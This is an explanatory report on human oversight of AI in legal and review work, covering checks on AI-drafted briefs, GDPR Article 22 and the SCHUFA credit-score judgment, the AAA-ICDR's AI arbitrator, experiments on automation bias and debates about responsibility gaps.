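Subtle errors are easier to miss. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight places in one motion where the authorities didn't support the claim, came from the wrong jurisdiction or were misquoted. The opposing lawyers had flagged only one quotation. Some judges now criticise lawyers who fail to report an opponent's fake citations, according to an ABA Journal report reposted by Currier (2026). That means more people check each brief, but one side has to pay to check the other's work.

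### The accuracy of legal research tools

Many legal research products retrieve real documents and then have a language model write an answer based on them. This should reduce invented cases, but the model can still misread the documents. Researchers at Stanford tested leading products in 2024 and found hallucinations in roughly 17% to 33% of answers. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that didn't support it, so the figures are not rates of fake cases. The products have changed a great deal since, so the figures shouldn't be applied to current versions.

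Hicks describes newer research by Harvey, a company that sells legal AI and so isn't an independent tester. The research found that even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped good arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that a court had set aside. A lawyer checking only for made-up cases would miss all of these errors.

Court records show that specialist legal AI tools still produce errors, but not how often. In April 2026, the Sixth Circuit dealt with a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, an AI product from the legal publisher that owns Westlaw. The court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". Vaquill AI found that 117 of the US entries involving lawyers identified the tool used, and in roughly 30 to 40 of those it was a product sold to lawyers. We can't tell from these counts whether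 specialist tools are safer than ChatGPT, because we don't know how many lawyers use each product.

### What software can check

Software can do some of the checking that lawyers skip. Free Law Project, a US non-profit, offers a program that compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in its database and flags those it can't find. A check like this should have flagged the 14 invented cases in the *Flycatcher* brief, if run before the judge saw them.

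| Question | Could software answer it alone? | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | Usually | A real case may be missing from the database |
| Does the quotation appear in it? | Usually | The words may come from a dissent |
| Is it still good law? | Often | A later court may have rejected only part of it |
| Does it support the point? | No, but software can flag doubts | The facts or the legal question may differ |
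| Should the client argue this? | No | The answer depends on the client's aims and the rest of the case |

Even checking that a cited case exists needs care, because an invented case can carry the citation of a real one. The program must therefore compare the names as well as the numbers. If it finds no match, it should ask the lawyer for a copy of the opinion rather than declare the case fake. Then, if a real case is blocked by mistake, the lawyer loses only a few minutes, which is minor compared with a sanction or a lost case.

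LawDistrict analyzed 3,609 errors and classed 53% as fabricated citations, 20% as false quotations and 26% as misrepresentations of real cases, according to Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings*. Checking that each case exists and each quotation is exact could therefore catch up to about 73% of them. The true share is probably lower, because courts notice a missing case more easily than a misleading description, and it may be falling. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit observed in February 2026 that the problem now often appears as false quotations or statements of law.

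Whether a case supports an argument is harder to check. Suppose a brief in the brake lawsuit described earlier quotes an opinion as saying that a manufacturer "must warn every past customer". The case exists, no later court has overturned it, and the words are on page 12, but there the judge is summarising the claimant's argument, which the court rejects on page 15. Software that only matches text would pass this citation. A language model given the full opinion might well catch the mistake, and a firm could measure how often it does by putting misdescribed cases in test briefs. Until a firm has done that, a clean result from the model is a weak reason not to read the opinion.

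The last question in the table remains difficult even when every citation is accurate. A company defending the brake claim might admit that it knew of a fault in order to argue that its warning was adequate. The admission could win this case but ruin the company's defence in fifty others. A lawyer who knows about the other cases can weigh that risk and ask the client, who would bear it, whether to take it.

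Courts could run the mechanical checks themselves when somebody submits a brief, and return it with a list of citations to confirm. This would be especially useful to people without lawyers, who account for most of the recorded cases and have no colleague to read their drafts. The checks would have caught the fake quotations in the first *Leiske* brief but not the false descriptions in the corrected one, which cited real cases and had dropped the quotation marks.

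## Legal decisions that a person must make: European credit scores and AI-drafted arbitration awards

A lawyer may file a brief that software wrote, provided the lawyer has checked it. For some decisions, the law requires a person to take part in deciding, not just to check the result. The European Union (EU) has such a rule for automated decisions about individuals, and in 2023 its highest court applied it to a German credit score.

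That rule doesn't govern arbitration, in which the parties to a dispute agree to let a private decision-maker settle it. Since November 2025, an American arbitration organisation has offered a service in which AI drafts the ruling, called an award, and a human arbitrator revises and signs it. Much like a bank employee looking at a credit score, the arbitrator formally decides after a machine has supplied an answer.

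### Which decisions Article 22 covers

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Cancelling someone's housing benefit has a legal effect. Examples in the regulation's preamble include refusing an online credit application and screening job applicants with no human intervention. Choosing which shoe advert to show someone would normally fall outside the rule.

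An organisation may fully automate a decision under three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented to it. Tighter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. A lender with its customers' consent could therefore refuse thousands of applications automatically, as long as a person reviews the refusals that applicants challenge.

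Because the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a company might try to avoid it by hiring a clerk to click "confirm". European data-protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidance they adopted in 2018. The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the computer's result without influencing it doesn't count as human involvement.

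### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to meet their payments and supplies the scores to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after getting negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her and how it had worked out her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that it only informed its clients, who made the decisions themselves.

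If that argument had succeeded, OQ would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the bank couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, would not have counted as having made a decision. The EU Court of Justice rejected the argument in December 2023 (case C-634/21). It interpreted "decision" broadly and held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when another business "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan almost every time.

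The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition, so an organisation that makes such a decision without a valid exception breaks the law even if nobody complains. The ruling didn't outlaw credit scores, because the German court still had to decide whether national law authorised them. In a 2025 ruling about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court added that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, which is roughly what OQ had wanted.

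The Court didn't define "draws strongly". If a bank's staff refuse 960 of 1,000 applicants with low scores, they may be following the score, or they may be reaching the same answer themselves by looking at low incomes and large debts. Nobody can tell which from the refusal rate alone, just as nobody could tell from the 97% approval rate in Claude Code whether developers were paying attention. Comparing applicants with similar incomes and debts but different scores would be more informative. If staff refused 90% of the low scorers and 20% of the high scorers in such a group, the score would be the main influence on their decisions. The 40 low scorers who got loans are also worth examining, because a bank whose staff really decide should be able to explain why they departed from the score.

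### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU and rewrote its own version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling (using personal data to assess or predict something about a person) produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement. British courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account but don't have to follow it, because it came after Brexit.

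The British test is close to the European authorities' guidance, but the two systems differ more in how they treat a decision that fails it. A British organisation may generally go ahead with such a decision if it informs the person and lets them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data. In the EU, the same decision is unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies.

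This difference probably affects how honest organisations are about the role of their staff. An EU lender without a usable exception has a strong reason to have a person review the software's output and to insist that the person decides. A British lender has less reason to do so, because admitting that the software decides mostly obliges it to offer safeguards. The British approach could therefore lead to fewer token reviewers, but also to more decisions that no person considers until the applicant objects.

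### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would replace the "right not to be subject" with a statement that organisations may make solely automated decisions in the three excepted situations. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, regards the present rule as a general ban that the proposal would loosen. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, warned that automation could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

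The new opening may matter less than these critics fear. A rule that forbids a decision unless one of three conditions holds permits the same decisions as a rule that allows it only if one of them holds. The change to the contract exception was more important. At present, a bank that calls automation "necessary" for its loan contracts must answer the objection that an employee could have made the decision. Barczentewicz (2026) explains in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* that the Commission wanted to remove this objection, so that an automated decision could be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Since loans and insurance policies are contracts, the exception might then have covered much of what is now prohibited.

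National governments negotiate such proposals in the Council of the EU. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early Council text that appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure. Barczentewicz, whose think tank had supported much of the Commission's proposal, describes a later Council draft, dated May 21, that kept the broader rewrite but restored the "right not to be subject". It moved the point about necessity into a recital, which can guide interpretation but doesn't bind in the way an article does. The draft would also require the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national privacy regulators, to specify criteria for these decisions.

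Reports that the Council dropped the change are only partly right. The Council reversed the most visible part but only weakened the part with the most practical effect. A judge who reads the recital could still accept that a bank's automated refusals are "necessary", and much would depend on the Board's guidelines.

The Council agreed its negotiating position on October 21, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). It had revised its text again since May, so the wording on Article 22 may have changed too. Talks with the European Parliament were to begin once Parliament had agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. In June, two parliamentary committees had published a joint draft that largely kept an earlier committee text's safeguards on automated decisions, according to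 MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). EU leaders wanted the whole package settled by the end of the year. No amendment to Article 22 appears to have become law by December 2026, so the original article and the SCHUFA judgment remain in force.

### What the AI Act asks of the overseer

Article 22 of the GDPR concerns whether a person took part in a decision, while Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be in a position to do it well. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that assess creditworthiness. *International Arbitration* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Akin Gump, points out that the list also includes systems that help judges interpret facts and law, or that do similar work "in alternative dispute resolution".

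The company that develops such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
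- interrupt it safely.

Article 14 requires people to confirm individual results only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Two people must normally confirm each match. A bank could satisfy Article 14 with a person on the loop and still breach Article 22 if nobody took part in the decision to refuse a particular loan.

Laws rarely name a psychological bias, but the duty this one creates is modest. The developer must enable overseers to stay aware of the bias, and a training session and an on-screen warning might be enough. Neither would show whether the overseers catch mistakes. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, knowing about security problems didn't seem to make developers more careful.

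These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the AI part of the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as credit assessment and dispute resolution, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It was adopted on June 29, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

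### How the AI arbitrator works

The American Arbitration Association and its international division, together known as the AAA-ICDR, launched their AI arbitrator on November 3, 2025. It handles two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone. Akin Gump adds that the claims are low in value and involve no complex questions of fact or law.

Suppose a subcontractor claims $40,000 for extra work on a school roof, and the main contractor replies that the subcontractor never gave the written notice their contract requires. Unless both sides choose the AI service, a human arbitrator handles the case in the traditional way. If both choose it, they upload their arguments and evidence, and the system summarises them. Each side reviews the summary and corrects any misunderstanding. The system then analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award. A human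 arbitrator reviews the draft, makes any changes and issues the final award.

AAA-ICDR (2025) describes the parties' review as the first level of human oversight. This step is unusual and probably useful, because the people who know the dispute best check the system's summary of their submissions before it reaches a conclusion. OQ had no such chance to correct SCHUFA's assessment of her before the lender refused. But the parties approve only the summary. If it is accurate and the system then gets the notice clause wrong, only the arbitrator can catch the mistake before the award becomes binding.

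AI drafting is acceptable here largely because the service is limited. The claims are small, which caps the loss from a bad award. No witnesses testify, so the arbitrator can judge the case by reading everything the system read. The parties' agreement also supplies some of the authority that a machine lacks. The AAA-ICDR plans to extend the service to other industries and higher-value claims, and later to disputes with more than two parties. Each extension would loosen one of those limits, so a good record on small roofing disputes would be weak evidence that the service could handle a $20 million claim.

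Consent could also weaken. Two arbitration lawyers predict in Law360 (2025) that companies will start including AI-assisted arbitration in their contracts. A small subcontractor who accepts a large builder's standard terms consents less freely than one who chooses the service after a dispute has begun. The lawyers suggest clauses that preserve the right to opt in or out when a case is filed, which would avoid most of this problem.

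### Savings without results

The AAA-ICDR projects that a typical case will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, according to Akin Gump. Akin Gump also reports that trials found savings of 20% to 25% in time and at least 35% in cost, but the Law360 article presents these figures as savings the AAA-ICDR expects.

The two time estimates don't match either. Cutting a 60-to-75-day case by 20% to 25% leaves about 45 to 60 days, while getting it down to 30 to 45 days would require a cut of about 44%, based on the midpoints. The smaller percentage may be a cautious minimum, since the lawyers on Law360 describe the savings as "starting around" that level. Until the AAA-ICDR publishes the number of cases, how it chose them and what it compared them with, both estimates are best treated as forecasts.

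Speed is also easier to measure than quality. The launch announcement has no results on the quality of awards, and neither law firm's account includes figures for how often arbitrators change the drafts, how large the changes are or how often they reverse the outcome. Akin Gump said in February 2026 that it would return to the subject once there was more reliable data on how users perceive the awards' quality. That data would be useful, but it would be an imperfect measure of actual quality, because the losing side may dislike a well-reasoned award and both sides may be happy with one that overlooks an important clause.

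### When adopting a draft is still deciding

The SCHUFA judgment concerns data protection and doesn't make an arbitrator's award unlawful. Its reasoning is still useful because the Court considered how much the machine's output determined the result, not just who formally announced it. A similar question may arise in arbitration law. According to the Law360 article, challenges to AI-assisted awards are likely to depend partly on whether the human arbitrator exercised independent judgment. The New York Convention, the main treaty on enforcing awards, requires awards to be "made by arbitrators", and Akin Gump warns that a losing party might resist enforcement abroad by arguing that the award did not meet this requirement.

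An arbitrator has a much better chance of deciding independently than the bank employee. SCHUFA's clients received a number and couldn't see how the agency had weighted the facts behind it. The arbitrator receives a reasoned draft along with the contract, emails and invoices it relies on. If the draft rejects the roofing claim for lack of written notice, the arbitrator can read the notice clause in the contract and disagree.

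Checking the draft against its sources can still miss errors. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) divides the mistakes in AI legal drafting into errors of commission, such as a misquoted document, and errors of omission, such as a missed precedent or fact. A reviewer can find a misquotation by looking up the source, but can find an omission only by redoing the work, because nothing in the draft points to what it leaves out. In the roofing dispute, the main contractor might have written in an email, "don't worry about the paperwork for this one". If the draft omits that email, an arbitrator can confirm every sentence in the draft and still sign the wrong award.

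The paper concludes that reviewing the output can't satisfy the duty even in principle, and that statistical methods don't apply to a single generated document. The first point seems right for omissions, at least when the reviewer reads only the draft. The second needs a qualification, because the AAA-ICDR can use an error rate from 500 past drafts to decide whether arbitrators should spend twenty minutes or five hours on each file, even though that rate can't prove that draft 501 is sound. The parties' review of the summary also helps with omissions, because the subcontractor would probably notice if the system overlooked the email that wins the case.

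Even an arbitrator who reads the whole file may leave part of the decision to the AI, because many disputes have more than one defensible answer. Two careful arbitrators might value the roof work at $28,000 and $36,000, and neither would be wrong. If the AI's draft puts the value at $28,000 and the arbitrator signs because that figure is reasonable, the arbitrator has decided that the answer is acceptable without choosing it over the other acceptable answers. Appeal courts often defer to lower courts in this way, but in those cases a judge has already made that choice.

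Whether this matters depends on what the parties agreed to. Two builders who want a quick, reasonable figure may be content with it. But if they chose the service because a human arbitrator "remains responsible for the decision", as an AAA-ICDR vice president told Akin Gump, they may have expected the arbitrator to choose the figure, not just tolerate it.

### Experiments with risk scores

Much of the early evidence comes from criminal justice, where courts use scores that estimate whether a defendant will miss a hearing or commit another offence. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen asked 554 online workers to predict such outcomes for real past defendants, and showed a risk score to some of the workers. Those who saw the score predicted less accurately than the score alone, and they poorly judged both their own accuracy and the score's. The score also raised their estimates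 more for Black defendants and lowered them more for white defendants, so the workers added a bias of their own to any already in the score.

The participants weren't judges, and their answers didn't send anyone to jail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed a trial in a real Wisconsin court that randomised which cases came with a risk assessment. The assessments didn't make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate, but replacing the judge with an algorithm would have made them worse. The two studies differ on whether the person or the score predicts better, so a result from one tool and one group of people may not apply to another.

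Human judgment varies too. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judging, lists evidence that judges are prone to confirmation bias, hindsight bias and anchoring, the pull of a number they have just seen. Studies of asylum cases have found extreme differences between the decisions of judges who were assigned cases at random. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) had German legal professionals throw loaded dice to produce a prosecutor's sentencing demand for a shoplifter. When the dice gave a demand of three months, the average sentence was about five months, and when they gave nine, it was about eight. If a number from a dice throw has that effect, a carefully argued figure in a draft award could well have a larger one.

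### A trial on debt judgments

The Superior Court of Los Angeles offers a closer parallel to reviewing a legal draft. When a company sues over an unpaid debt and the debtor doesn't respond, the company can ask for a default judgment, a win without a hearing. Only 6% of defendants in the court's debt cases respond. Staff lawyers review up to 30,000 of these requests a year. Each file averages 55 pages, and the lawyers spend about four minutes on it, checking more than a dozen legal requirements.

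*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. Of these, 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over, and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none on the requirements the researchers studied, though six had defects serious enough to prevent judgment. The court was in effect adopting a draft that the creditor had written, which shows that human sign-off can become a formality even when, as here, no AI is involved.

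Worledge and colleagues then built an assistant that checks each requirement, recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and links to the passages it relied on. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Students had up to ten minutes per case. The table shows how often each arrangement gave the correct answer.

| | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI |
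|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven requirements | 88% | 93% | 94% |
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

Students with the assistant were also about 26% faster on each requirement. They caught most of the AI's mistakes but sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that unassisted students got right.

The students clearly did better with the AI assistant, but it is much less clear that they improved on its work. Together they scored about one percentage point higher than the AI alone, a difference that Worledge and colleagues don't claim is statistically significant, and they did worse than the AI on the last requirement in the table. On accuracy alone, the trial gives the court a good reason to add AI to human review but only a weak reason to keep the human. The other functions of sign-off matter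 more here than usual, because almost no debtors turn up to argue.

Overall accuracy also doesn't show the errors that matter most to debtors. In 11 reviews of cases with defects that should have blocked judgment, unassisted students caught eight and assisted students caught nine, which is too small a difference to show that the assistant helped. The improvement was larger for defects that should have reduced the amount, where catches rose from 11 of 18 to 17 of 18. For the most serious category, the assistant also cut the share of valid requests that students wrongly rejected from about 18% to 9%. Most of the gain in accuracy came from fewer of these wrongful rejections, which mainly benefits creditors.

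Some features of the design may have affected the comparison. If a student ran out of time, the website marked the unfinished requirements as satisfied, which could have hidden defects more often in the slower, unassisted group. The researchers also built the tool they tested. To check for bias, they changed defendants' names to suggest a different race or gender and found almost no change in the AI's accuracy. But they checked the AI by itself, whereas Green and Chen had found the bias in how people responded to the machine.

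The students reviewed recommendations on separate, factual requirements, not a finished judgment. There is less experimental evidence on longer legal writing. Worledge and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz in which 59 law students did drafting assignments, some of them with GPT-4. Access to GPT-4 saved a lot of time and changed the quality little or not at all. However, the study tested writing with AI, not reviewing a complete draft and deciding whether to sign it.

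### Whether the remedies work

One proposed remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Green and Chen tested this in a second study, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), along with other changes such as explanations and feedback, on predictions about defendants and loan applicants. Some of the changes improved performance, but under every condition participants could not judge how accurate the score was, did not rely on it more when it was more accurate, and responded to it in a biased way.

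Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) got a more encouraging result in *To Trust or to Think*. Their 199 participants chose ingredient swaps to reduce the carbohydrates in meals, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Participants followed bad advice less often when they had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it than when they saw the advice and an explanation straight away. They still followed bad advice sometimes, and they tended to dislike the designs that worked best. An organisation that chooses its software by asking staff which version they prefer may therefore pick one that encourages over-reliance.

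Another remedy is to provide citations, as the Los Angeles assistant does. It saved the most time on requirements that meant searching many pages for a particular fact, which is consistent with the idea that people benefit most from answers they can check faster than they can find. But every assisted student saw the citations, so we can't tell from the trial how much they contributed. Worledge and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with 206 law students, by Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in which AI highlighting in the original complaint cut reading time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. This suggests that pointing people to the evidence may be a better use of AI than summarising it for them. But highlighting would not alert readers to a crucial email that the system failed to highlight.

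More time may also help. The unassisted students had ten minutes and a checklist, and they rejected more defective cases than the court had. They were also more willing to reject valid ones, so part of the difference was probably due to greater suspicion. Still, giving 30,000 requests ten minutes each instead of four would take 3,000 extra hours a year, less than the work of two full-time lawyers at 1,800 hours each. That is little extra work if it prevents even a few hundred of the erroneous judgments, which Worledge and colleagues estimate may exceed a thousand a year.

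None of these experiments tested arbitrators or the remedy that Article 14 names, which is making people aware of automation bias. An arbitrator could read the parties' documents and note who should win, and roughly how much, before opening the AI's draft. The AI would still save the arbitrator hours of writing, and the note would provide some evidence of independent judgment if the losing side challenged the award.

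The AAA-ICDR could use such notes to measure how much its drafts influence the outcome. Suppose that in 100 randomly chosen cases, arbitrators decided before reading the draft, and their conclusions differed from the draft's in 20. In another 100 cases, arbitrators read the draft first and departed from it in only 5. The drafts would then be changing the result in roughly 15 of every 100 cases. This would tell the parties how much of the decision came from the arbitrator who signed it, but a separate panel would have to judge whether the changes were improvements.

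## Who answers for an approval that no person made

When AI drafts an arbitration award, the losing party can still ask the arbitrator to defend it. With a fully automated approval, there is no equivalent person to ask, because no human considered the case. Critics worry that this creates an accountability gap, in which a decision does harm and nobody can fairly or effectively be held to answer for it. Whether there is a gap depends on what "accountability" means, and people use the word for at least four different things.

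### Explanation, blame, payment and correction

Suppose a payroll company lets an AI reviewer approve small code changes. It approves a nine-line change to how the software handles bank codes. A coding agent wrote the change, it passed the tests, and no person read it. On payday, 4,000 warehouse workers employed by one of the company's customers receive nothing. The company takes six days to fix the problem. Meanwhile, 500 of the workers pay a $35 overdraft fee each, $17,500 in all, and some fall behind on their rent.

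| | Meaning | Who could provide it here |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Giving the reasons for the decision | The manager who wrote the approval policy can say why small changes skip human review, but perhaps nobody can say why the reviewer missed this fault |
| Blame | Deserving criticism or punishment | Possibly nobody, if the engineer and the manager both acted sensibly |
| Payment | Making good the loss | The employer still owes the wages, but the workers may be left with the overdraft fees |
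| Correction | Having the power to undo the harm and prevent a repeat | The payroll company can reverse the change and resend the wages, but only the AI supplier can retrain the model |

The overdraft fees are hard to recover because the workers have no contract with the payroll company, and its contract with their employer may well exclude such losses. Some wage laws would make the employer pay, although it may never have heard of the AI reviewer. The workers can reach only their own human resources department, which can do little more than open a support ticket.

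If an engineer had approved the change, the company could have asked that engineer for reasons, criticised the review and demanded a fix, but the engineer almost certainly wouldn't have paid the fees. A signature therefore never guaranteed all four of these, though it did give people someone to approach first.

Philosophers make similar distinctions. *Owning Decisions* uses "accountability" for blame and legal sanctions, which are fair only if the person knew what they were doing and had control over it. It uses "answerability" for the duty to give reasons. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* points out that some writers on responsibility and AI focus on punishment and others on answerability, so they can seem to disagree when they are discussing different things.

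### Matthias's responsibility gap

The best-known argument that nobody can be blamed comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004). It starts from the condition that people are responsible for an action only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives. This works well enough for ordinary machines. The operator knows from the manual what the machine will do and is responsible for using it, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does something else. Sometimes nobody is at fault and society shares the cost, for example through insurance.

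Machines that learn don't fit the usual ways of assigning responsibility, because they change their own behaviour while in use. Matthias imagines a lift that has adapted to a building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted or prevented this, because the lift had changed its own program's settings. Inspecting a neural network doesn't help much either, because it contains no list of what it has learned, and people have to work that out by testing it. A system that learns by trial and error also has to make some errors to improve.

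Matthias thinks we can't give up such machines, because simpler programs can't do the same work. That leaves a responsibility gap, in which blaming a person would be unjust and there is nobody else to blame.

He considers human sign-off and dismisses it. One of his examples is software that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no specialist. He says nobody would need the machine if an expert could check every result. This seems too strong, because a machine can be useful even if a person reviews its work. In the Los Angeles debt trial, students who checked an AI's recommendations were faster than students who worked without them. His point applies better to the AI reviewers at Intercom and in Claude Code, which were introduced because people couldn't properly review everything.

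The rest of the argument only partly fits today's automated reviewers. Most don't learn while they work. The model stays the same until the supplier releases a new version, so a company can test the same reviewer it plans to use. Nobody at the payroll company could have predicted that the model would miss this particular fault, but they could have found out roughly how often it misses faults. Matthias replies that a statistic doesn't guarantee against errors, so it doesn't help decide who is responsible.

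That reply is hard to accept, because people often deserve blame for taking a known risk even if they didn't know who would get hurt. A manager who knows that an AI reviewer misses one dangerous change in six, and still lets it approve payments code, has enough knowledge and control to be blamed for that choice. Matthias comes close to this view in a footnote, where he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers. In such cases, the blame falls on the person who decided to let software approve changes.

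If that decision was reasonable, there is still nobody to blame. The company may have tested the AI reviewer, kept it away from sensitive code as far as it could, and been unlucky. But a careful human reviewer can be unlucky too, and we don't usually think somebody must be to blame for that.

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, although his argument is about blame. A company can owe compensation for harm it couldn't have foreseen, so a gap in blame doesn't necessarily leave the harm uncompensated. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* also classifies his argument as one about culpability, and treats the difficulty of explaining a complex system's behaviour as a separate gap.

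### The reply that existing practices are enough

The philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), he describes moral responsibility as a flexible process that can take in new technologies. Wanting people to suffer for what they did is only one reason we hold them to account. In a passage quoted in *Find the Gap*, he adds that we also want to help them learn from their mistakes and discourage them from repeating the harm. The workers could tell the payroll company's managers how the failure harmed them and demand changes, whether or not any manager deserved punishment.

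A companion paper, Tigard's *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* (2021), is clearer about which kind of responsibility survives. It focuses on answerability, the demand that an agent say why it did one thing instead of another. Tigard concedes that it will be difficult, in a strictly moral sense, to hold anyone to account for technological harms, because very often nobody deserves punishment. Matthias reached a similar conclusion about blame.

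Tigard also explores designing some devices, such as personal assistants, to recognise and respond to people's demands for answers, though he doesn't claim this would make a machine answerable in the full human sense. Coeckelbergh, whom he discusses, thinks only people can give reasons, so people must answer on the machine's behalf. But this leaves open which people, as Coeckelbergh says in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*. In the payroll case, the engineer would have some reason to refer the workers to the manager who wrote the policy, the manager to refer them to the AI supplier, and the supplier to say that the payroll company chose how to use the model.

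Matthias and Tigard are therefore less opposed than they seem. Matthias asks whether anyone deserves blame for what the machine did, while Tigard asks whether people can still demand reasons and better conduct, and neither addresses who should pay the overdraft fees.

Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some responsibility gaps may be welcome. In a tragic choice every option wrongs somebody, and it can be a relief if no person has to carry the blame. That could apply to rationing scarce medical treatment, but it fits most security and legal review poorly, because a better decision was usually available and somebody ought to learn why the system didn't make it.

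### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on somebody who had little control over what happened. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names this pattern after the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system. Elish adds that a system's design and the press coverage of an accident can both push blame towards operators, who tend to become "liability sponges".

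One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut itself down as planned, but a relief valve opened and then jammed, letting water drain out. Backup pipes couldn't replace the lost water because somebody had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed the valve's position.

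The control room also had no direct indicator of the cooling-water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the remaining pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made it worse, but she objects that this account leaves out the people who designed a control room without the necessary information, the managers who had ignored trouble with the same filters for weeks, and the regulators who had paid too little attention to valve maintenance.

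An operator can be careless and still take more than a fair share of the blame. Elish also mentions the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the inattention that automation encourages. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and was sentenced to three years' probation, while prosecutors brought no criminal case against Uber.

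This problem remains when sign-off is removed. If nobody approved the payroll change, people may suspect the engineer who asked the agent for it, or whoever was on call that evening. Suppose the on-call engineer was watching forty releases, each of which reached customers within minutes. The company could truthfully say that a person was monitoring and able to intervene, although no one could have checked all forty. Amazon's "user error" explanation of the Kiro incident exposed the engineer to some of the same risk of blame.

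A fairer approach is to ask what each person could have changed and how much effort it would have taken. The on-call engineer could have stopped the faulty release only by noticing it among forty, while the manager could have excluded payments code from automatic approval by adding one line to a policy file.

### Green's case against mandatory oversight

Ben Green, who co-authored the risk-score experiments described earlier, argues that policies requiring human oversight can make accountability worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 such policies and found two flaws. People generally can't do the oversight the policies require. The policies also create a false sense of security, which legitimises faulty algorithms and lets both agencies and suppliers avoid accountability for the harm those algorithms cause.

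There is a good deal of evidence for the first flaw. Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than a hundred studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. They did worse on decision tasks but better on tasks that involved creating something. Working together also tended to hurt performance when the AI was better than the people and improve it when it wasn't, so better models could leave less for a human overseer to add.

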